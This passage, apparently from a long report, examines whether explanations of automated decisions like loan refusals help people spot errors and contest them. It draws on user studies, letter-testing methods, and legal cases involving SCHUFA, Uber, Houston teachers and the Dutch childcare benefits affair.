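The percentages are the share of people who judged each decision correctly. Almost everyone noticed the false data. But the more people learned about how the model decided, the less likely they were to object when its logic was bad. People with the plain list accepted the correct refusal as often as the others did, so they weren't just challenging every decision.

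Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the lender had followed it, not whether it made sense. With the plain data list, 62% thought they had enough information and 72% were confident they could challenge a wrong decision. With the rule included, these figures were 16 and 4 points higher, respectively, but overall accuracy fell from 82% to 75%.

This is awkward for the lender's one-page letter, which states the points and the threshold. Applicants might check the sum, find that it is right and give up, even if their bank caused the missed payment. The lender could add what the sum leaves out: "Our calculation does not take into account why you missed a payment, how long you have been in your job or what other savings you have. Tell us if any of these matter." It should still show the points, because without them an applicant cannot tell whether correcting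 an entry would change the result. The added wording would also need testing.

The 92% is probably too high for real letters. Participants had the true facts on the same screen, whereas the refused applicant has to find a bank statement from March 2025. The verdicts on the last two refusals are also debatable, because a decision there counted as "wrong" if it differed from the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment.

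### Whether explanations help reviewers

If the applicant does appeal, an employee has to notice that the model was wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The standardised difference was −0.23, which is usually considered small. Combining them improved performance when the people alone were better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI alone was better.

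Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right for 75% of the cars. Adding explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People made more correct decisions overall, but mostly because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right.

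In an appeal, the system may not be usually right. With the useful explanation in the lender's example, 24 people appeal and 16 of them were wrongly refused. If reviewers behaved like the participants in the car experiment, they would get this many of the 24 right:

- without an explanation: 8 × 0.699 + 16 × 0.400 = 12.0
- with an explanation: 8 × 0.746 + 16 × 0.377 = 12.0

The benefit disappears. Trained reviewers with the original documents should do better than laypeople judging cars, but the lender has no grounds to assume that its model's explanations will be the reason.

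Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. This made them override wrong advice less often, 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. They took agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, although the system was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or not. If the lender's model and a credit agency's score both support refusal, a reviewer could likewise take this as confirmation, even when both are based on the same false entry.

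Experts do not reliably benefit from explanations either. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised 116 clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. The later *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a modest improvement among 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% to 82.7%, though 20 of them got worse while 34 got better. The medical imaging review describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

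The content of an explanation seems to matter. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checking facts with an AI system received explanations that picked out the relevant evidence and related it to the system's verdict or certainty. They relied on wrong advice no more than people without explanations did, whereas fluent summaries had misled people in earlier studies. However, participants in the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reported using explanations less when the system was wrong and they needed them most (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%).

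Another approach is to give reviewers arguments on both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often language models convinced people of wrong answers. For people who knew something about a problem but weren't sure they could solve it, listing the points for and against the answer worked best, and summarizing the model's reasoning trace did the most harm. Most reviewers are probably in this position, since they know about lending but not about this applicant. So the lender should show them the bank statement and the best case for approval alongside the reasons for refusal.

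An explanation can also have a narrower purpose, such as making people's decisions fairer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness had this effect on non-experts' decisions about imaginary parole candidates. This result doesn't show that reviewers would notice a wrongly recorded missed payment.

### A test to run before sending letters

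A lender can adapt these experiments to test its own letters. It gives each participant a letter and a folder of documents belonging to an imaginary applicant, and sets three tasks:

1. Find the planted error. In half of the folders, one document contradicts the letter, for example a bank statement showing that the applicant paid on time in March 2025. In the other half, everything matches.
2. Predict a changed case. Would the lender have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 50,000, with the same balance and missed payment? It would not, because the score would be 300 + 200 + 40 − 60 = 480. With a balance of 6,000 as well, it would be 500 and the answer would be yes.
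3. Choose the next step. The options could be to send the bank statement to the review team by 15 January, save more and reapply, or complain to the ombudsman straight away. The right choice depends on the folder.

The test must include folders without errors, because otherwise a letter that alarmed everyone into complaining would get full marks. A fair score is the share of people who challenge a wrong refusal minus the share who challenge a right one. In the appeals example, this is 80 − 10 = 70 points for the useful explanation, 50 − 25 = 25 for no explanation and 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 for the reassuring one. The lender should count people who give up halfway as wrong, as Belton and colleagues did.

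Each participant should get one of three letters at random: the real letter, a one-sentence refusal, or a courteous letter that explains nothing. Belton and colleagues did not include a group that received no explanation, because judging a decision without any information seemed pointless. Applicants often have to do that, so the lender needs the comparison. If participants do no better with the real letter than with the courteous one, its contents are not helping them.

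A good first test is to ask ten people to read the letter aloud and say what they would do. If one reader in five misunderstands a sentence, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the ten will (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Comparing two letters reliably takes more people. If 70% of people find a planted error with one letter and 80% with the other, the lender needs about 290 people per letter, all given a planted error, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

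The pass mark is a judgement. A reasonable standard would be that 80% of people find the error and choose the right next step, and that the letter produces clearly better results than the one-sentence refusal. Given what Röber and colleagues found, the prediction task should be more lenient if nobody can read the model. In that case, the lender could ask only about changes that the letter covers. Reviewers need a test too, with refusals known to be wrong mixed into their ordinary files.

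British lenders already have a reason to test whether people can use their explanations. Belton and colleagues point out that the FCA's rules require firms, where appropriate, to test and monitor whether their communications help consumers make informed decisions, although the rules do not specifically cover explanations of AI.

Even a good test uses imaginary refusals and participants who lose nothing by getting them wrong. Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of what happened to individuals whose cases were handled with AI in the UK justice system, only evaluations from the tool operators' point of view. A lender that keeps rechecking refusals nobody appealed would learn something about the people affected, which these evaluations leave out.

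### Readers whom the average hides

Online panels consist mostly of people who are comfortable reading instructions on a screen. Shymanski and colleagues accepted only participants with an approval rate of at least 98% for their work on the panel, and Mishra and colleagues required fluent German. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude some of the people whom lenders refuse.

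A good average can hide poor results in one group. If 84% of 900 ordinary participants pass but only 44% of 100 people with limited numeracy do, the overall pass rate is 80%. The lender should recruit enough people from each group it serves and apply the pass mark to each group separately.

Each translation needs its own test in that language. "Account balance" can easily be mistranslated as money the applicant owes, and a bilingual employee who already knows what the letter means may not notice. The lender should ask readers to say in their own words what happened and what they can do about it. It also has to make sure the review team can handle replies in that language.

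Some people with disabilities can use the letter only if it is in a suitable format. Screen-reading software reads a table cell by cell, so a blind applicant may hear "minus 60" well after "missed payments" and not connect them. Writing a full sentence for each factor avoids this problem. Large-print, audio and simplified versions should each be tested separately. If the lender takes two weeks to produce one, the deadline for a review should be extended by two weeks. Someone who cannot write should be able to appeal by phone or through a person they choose.

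Limited numeracy matters most in lending, because the one-page letter contains more than twenty numbers. The letter would be easier to follow if it began with the fact that decided the case: "You would have got the loan if our records had not shown a missed payment in March 2025." Readers will also understand "another 6,000 in your account" more easily than "10 points per thousand". The points can go on a second page.

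A simplified letter has to pass the same test, with errors planted in each of the facts used in the decision. If the lender cuts the income figure to save space, more people will finish the letter, but an applicant who earns 55,000 will no longer be able to find out that the lender recorded 40,000.

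## Using an explanation to contest a decision

Suppose the applicant who scored 440 finds the bank statement for March 2025 and sees that they paid on time. They already know from the lender's one-page letter which entry to dispute, who reported it, that they would have got the loan without it, and where to write by 15 January. One email may settle the matter. People with a vaguer letter have to get these facts first. If the company is uncooperative, an applicant may need a regulator or a court.

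### Asking in the right order

An applicant whose letter mentions only "insufficient credit standing" has to ask for more detail. Asking about the specific decision, identified by its date, is better than asking how the model works, which invites a generic description. The applicant can ask which facts the lender used, where each came from, whether the lender bought a score and from whom, and whether an employee took part in the decision.

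The applicant should ask both the lender and the credit agency for copies of their data before demanding a correction, because correcting an error can destroy the evidence of it. If the agency deletes the false entry and the applicant only then asks what it held in November, the reply may not show the entry.

Deadlines can also work against the applicant. The GDPR gives a company one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. If the deadline to ask for a review is 15 January, someone who writes to the lender on 20 December may get a lawful reply on 20 January, five days too late. A fair lender would pause the review deadline until it had replied, but not every lender will, so the applicant should object before 15 January and send the details later.

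Requests for an explanation usually fail because the company sends no reply or a generic one, like Dun & Bradstreet's remark to CK about "equal weighting".

### When the company says its method is secret

Companies can also openly refuse to disclose how they reach a decision. The law long allowed the German credit agency SCHUFA to keep its weights secret. In a ruling that Blasek (2025) dates to 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that people could find out which facts an agency took into account. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, they had no right to know the formula for weighing those facts or the make-up of the groups the agency compared them with.

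That was before the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the CJEU has since left it to authorities and courts to weigh claims of secrecy. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice returned to the subject in four cases about letters SCHUFA sent in 2023. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the cases from the written judgments. Each letter listed the data SCHUFA stored about the person and the scores it had sent to companies in the previous twelve months, with dates, rating levels and a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the scores from the data, and in 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Dresden ordered it to tell them more.

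SCHUFA appealed and won all four cases, which now go back to Dresden for a new hearing. The Federal Court of Justice held that an agency owes this explanation only for a score that was decisive, and Dresden must check each score separately. In their written reasons, however, the judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. Nicolas (2026) reported in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the letters of 2023 do not meet that standard. The judges left it to Dresden to decide how much detail is enough.

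The detail in an explanation matters a lot because the types of data are broad. One covers past payment defaults, another the length of a person's credit history, and another general facts such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses. An explanation such as "We rated your past payments as poor, and they counted more than anything else" would show a refused applicant where to look for an error. To tell whether correcting it would have got them the loan, they would still need the points or a counterfactual.

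### What the claimants have to prove

Claimants have to show that the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences, such as a refused contract. German courts had disagreed about how to show this. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that higher regional courts, including those in Nuremberg and Munich, demanded concrete evidence linking the score to the individual decision and dismissed claims without it. An applicant can hardly provide this evidence, because the bank holds it.

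The Federal Court of Justice named six appeal courts that had required consumers to prove too much. A consumer initially has to show only that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company rejected them soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score determined the rejection, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that, for example by showing that the company had another reason.

An applicant can show that a company relied on a SCHUFA score by comparing the date of the refusal with the date SCHUFA sent the score, which is listed in SCHUFA's own letters. The applicant has a strong case if SCHUFA sent the score on the morning of the refusal, but a refusal two months later would be much harder to link to the score. Waiting is risky because the tables in the 2023 letters went back only twelve months.

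Claimants also have to ask precisely. The judges found two parts of the four claimants' requests too vague, and the claimants now have to rewrite those parts. Precision is hard for people who are asking because they do not know how the score works, but they could copy the list that the Vienna court's expert drew up in CK's case.

People can also easily ask about the wrong score. Besides the scores it sells, SCHUFA computed a "base score" only for consumers themselves, and the judges questioned whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers this score. In Blasek's example, someone has a base score of 99.62%, a score of 9955 for banks and a score of 9988 for mail-order companies. Even a perfect explanation of the base score would not tell this person why a bank refused them, so they should ask about the score the bank received.

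### An explanation that comes after the damage

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the easier standard of proof. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows at once, the court assumes the two are connected. This makes it harder for banks and SCHUFA to send people back and forth between them. But Hubrig objects that people get the full explanation only after the loan has fallen through or the flat has gone to someone else. In Hubrig's view, the court has turned a right to control one's own data into a means of limiting damage afterwards.

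The objection is strong for someone who is about to look for a flat and wants to know whether closing an old bank account will hurt their chances. It is weaker when the problem is a false entry. Anyone can ask for a copy of their stored data at any time, whether or not they have been refused, so the applicant could have found the entry for March 2025 before applying, but could not have demanded to know how much it would count. The published points for SCHUFA's new score provide much of this information, though not for people whose bank still uses an older score.

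### Correcting the data and reopening the decision

Once the applicant knows what the entry says and where it came from, they can dispute it. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and the agency must normally pass the correction on to the companies that received the false version. The applicant needs to know the source so that the error can be corrected there. If the lender amends only its own file, the missed payment will reappear in the agency's next report.

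If the bank that reported the missed payment insists that its records are right, the applicant can ask the agency to restrict its use of the entry while the agency checks it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

Correcting the data does not reverse the refusal. The decision of 12 November stands until the lender runs the application again without the missed payment and gets a score of 500. The applicant should therefore ask for the correction and a new decision on the original application at the same time. Otherwise the lender may correct the data without reconsidering the loan.

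Even a proven error in a Houston teacher's score was almost impossible to correct. The school district rated teachers with a program called EVAAS, which used pupils' test results to estimate each teacher's contribution. The district treated low scores as grounds for dismissal but didn't check them, and the supplier, SAS, kept the calculation secret from both the teachers and the district. The district told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everybody else's scores.

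The teachers' union and several of its members sued. Their expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having much more access to the software than a teacher would get. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything, reasoning that if a public body makes such decisions with a secret method that prevents a fair hearing, the proper remedy is to end the policy and let the method stay secret. That autumn, the district agreed in a settlement not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

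The teachers were probably better off with no explanation than with a mediocre one, such as a rough list of factors. Given such a list, each teacher might have had to find an error in their own score. Instead, they could challenge the whole procedure, as the Medicaid recipients in Idaho had. But this argument relied on the constitutional right to due process, which binds public employers, so the applicant could not use it against a private lender.

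### What makes a human review real

A decision can seem wrong even when the record is right, for example when a computer failure at the applicant's bank made the payment late. The applicant then needs a person who can depart from the formula. To ask for one effectively, they have to know that no person has reviewed their case yet and that the formula doesn't take into account the reasons for a late payment.

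The GDPR's strictest rules apply only to solely automated decisions, so companies have an incentive to describe even a brief human look as a review. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered such a case in April 2023. Uber had shut several drivers out of its app for alleged fraud and told them little more than that. It said a specialist team had assessed each case, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed. It found that the employees' part in the decisions was hardly more than symbolic, and that nobody at Uber had talked to the drivers in person before shutting them out. The drivers therefore had a right to know what the accusations were based on.

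In related cases decided on the same day, the judges ordered Uber and a competitor, Ola, to explain several automated systems, including ones that estimated how likely a driver was to commit fraud. Neither company convinced the judges that trade secrets justified withholding the main factors from the drivers.

A driver who learns which cancelled trips the software flagged can explain why they cancelled them, but no driver can disprove a general accusation of "fraud". In October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not properly complied with a judgment requiring it to provide such an explanation, and set the accumulated penalties at €584,000.

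In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions made without any human review between 2018 and 2022, as the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirmed in October. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, humans played no part in these decisions, and blocked drivers could no longer earn anything through the app. "Drivers were deactivated without warning," the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

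Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed the fine, so no court has confirmed it yet. The company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that the fine is disproportionate (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR so far.

*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Dutch authority's draft guidance, which requires that a reviewer have real authority to overrule the system. That authority is necessary, but the reviewer also needs enough time and the right incentives. An employee of the lender who handles 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is not enough to read a bank statement and phone the bank. An employee who has to justify every approval in writing, but can confirm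 a refusal with one click, will confirm a lot of refusals, so the lender should ask for written reasons either way.

The organization should also compare its reviewers' results with an independent check. If they have upheld 1,000 refusals in a row, but an auditor finds that one refusal in twenty was wrong, their reviews are not catching errors.

### How much must the reviewer know about the system?

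A 1976 House of Lords decision about schools in Tameside requires public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to find out the relevant information. British public lawyers have argued from this that an official who adopts an AI system's recommendation must know enough about the system to judge what the recommendation is worth, because otherwise the software has in effect made the decision.

The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2020, this time under equality law, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. South Wales Police had used facial recognition software to search crowds for wanted people, but had never satisfied itself that the software was free of bias by race or sex. The supplier would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges called this understandable, but held that the police still had their own duty to look into possible discrimination.

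Judges rely on blood tests without being able to carry them out, and nobody expects a benefits official to follow a neural network's calculations. A reasonable minimum is that the official knows what the system predicts, which facts it ignores, how often it is wrong, and whether it handles cases like the one at hand badly. An official who knows none of this has no basis for disagreeing with the system, though even a well-informed official can defer to it too readily, as the participants in the used-car experiment did.

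Public law does not bind the invented lender, but its reviewers could work to the same minimum.

### Taking the case outside

If the review team upholds the refusal, the applicant can go to an ombudsman, a data protection authority or a court. These bodies need a specific claim to examine. An ombudsman can check "Your agency reported one missed payment in March 2025, and here is the bank statement" in an afternoon. If the applicant says only "They treated me unfairly", that may be equally true, but the ombudsman has to find the error.

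Outside bodies can be very slow. In 2020, French drivers filed the complaint that led to the Uber fine. In an Austrian case reproduced by gesetzefinden.at (2026), a mail-order company looked up someone's credit score in April 2019, and the country's highest administrative court was still considering the right to an explanation of it in June 2026. An applicant who needs a car loan to get to a new job cannot wait seven years, which is a good reason to put as much as possible into the first letter, when doing so costs the lender almost nothing.

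Courts also fail people when they correctly apply a bad rule. For years, the Dutch tax office accused parents of childcare benefit fraud over mistakes as small as a missing signature and demanded the entire benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a self-learning program gave applications a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials had no information about why the program had scored those applications so high. Some parents who asked for their files got pages of blacked-out text. The highest administrative court upheld the full repayments until October 2019.

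An explanation of the risk scores could have exposed the use of nationality years earlier, but it would have done much less about the repayments. The explanation "You must repay everything because a signature is missing" accurately described how the office had decided, and judges accepted it. The rule itself needed justifying, and it changed only after the national ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament and a lawyer who saw the same pattern in many families' cases had pursued the matter for years. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month, and the state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each.

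### What the applicant can win

An applicant who wins may get only the explanation, as the SCHUFA claimants hope to, or a corrected file, or a new decision. Applicants who have lost money in the meantime can also claim compensation, and the wording of the explanation can determine whether that claim succeeds.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) advises that anyone seeking a substantial sum over a credit report must prove a specific loss, such as a rejected loan or a higher interest rate. It mentions a claimant who recovered interest at the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg. If the refused applicant borrowed 10,000 elsewhere for a year at 11%, when the lender would have charged 7%, the false entry cost them 400. To recover that from whoever was responsible for the entry, they have to show that the lender would otherwise have approved the loan.

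Suppose a refusal letter says, "Without the missed payment, you would have scored 500 and we would have approved the loan." If the missed payment was recorded in error, that sentence is proof that the error caused the refusal. If the letter had only listed income, balance and payment history as the main factors, whoever made the error could argue that the lender would have refused anyway. The lender's lawyers may therefore advise against the more exact sentence, at least when the lender made the error, so it is unwise to let the lender choose the wording.

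Distress and damage to a person's reputation are harder to prove. To get compensation for a breach of the GDPR, a person has to show that they suffered some harm. BGH (2025) concerned an unlawful negative report to SCHUFA. The Federal Court of Justice considered how much a claimant must say about such harm, and partly set aside a judgment against the claimant.

### Should individuals have to do this work?

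All of this is a lot to ask of a loan applicant, so Gillis and Simons's objection to relying on isolated individuals is persuasive here. The lender refused 600 applicants because of the same faulty data transfer. If one in ten notices the error and sees the dispute through, 60 people get their loans and 540 do not. Those 540 are likely to include many of the people with the least time, money and confidence.

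The disputes described here also suggest that people seldom win alone:

| Dispute | What people had to go on | What made the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers, 2014–2017 | A score that nobody could check | The union showed that no teacher could contest a score | No more dismissals based on unverifiable scores |
| Uber and Ola drivers, 2020–2023 | For some, little more than the word "fraud" | Judges looked at what Uber's reviewers had really done | An order to explain, then penalties for Uber |
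| Uber fine, 2020–2026 | Sudden loss of access to the app | A joint complaint and a regulator's investigation | A fine under appeal; Uber stopped the practices |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Repayment demands and blacked-out files | Pressure from outside the courts | Compensation and a government's resignation |
| SCHUFA claimants, 2023–2026 | Scores and ratings without the weights | An easier rule of proof | New hearings in Dresden |

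However, the table is biased towards cases where a company or public body explained its decision badly or not at all, because these are more likely to become famous disputes. When a company explains a refusal properly, discovers its mistake and approves the loan within a fortnight, nobody goes to court and no newspaper reports it. The table therefore shows what happens when explanations fail, but gives little evidence of how often a good explanation lets someone contest a decision successfully without help.

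Even the collective cases started with individuals. The complaint against Uber came from 171 French drivers, and a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, compiled their experiences. A union can do the same with refusal letters. If fifty members bring in letters that each give the source and date of the damaging entry, the union can compare them and see that all fifty entries share a date. It couldn't find that pattern if the letters cited only "insufficient credit standing". Individual explanations are therefore part of the evidence that groups need, as well as an alternative to group action.

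Unions are well placed to do this for teachers and drivers, who share an employer or an app and often know one another. The App Drivers and Couriers Union supported the drivers in Amsterdam. Refused borrowers have no such connection, so they depend more on consumer groups, which can sometimes sue in their own name. In LG Düsseldorf (2026), a consumer group sued a telecom company, partly over how it had handled a consumer's request for their data. A German consumer group lost at the Federal Court of Justice when it tried to stop mobile phone companies from passing customers' data to SCHUFA without consent, as heise online's *BGH* reports.

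Groups could also use information that would overwhelm an individual. The SAFE Finance Blog questions whether the CJEU helped consumers by treating a complex formula as too hard for them to follow. Most applicants could do nothing with a formula, but a consumer group could hire a statistician to test it and tell thousands of people the results. Courts should consider that the person asking may have help when they decide what a company must disclose.

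Regulators have the strongest powers, since they can demand records on everybody and look for patterns that no applicant could see. But they choose their own priorities, and a fine does not compensate anyone. The €824,990,000 will not go to the drivers, who would have to claim their lost income separately. In the benefits affair, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of parents' nationality, and the money moved from one part of the state to another.

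The objection is therefore a good argument against relying on individuals alone, but they still need specific explanations to help themselves or to supply evidence for a joint complaint. Lawmakers could do more to make one person's effort help others. If one of the 600 applicants proves that the entry is false, the lender should have to search its records for the same agency and date, and reopen the other 599 applications without waiting to be asked.
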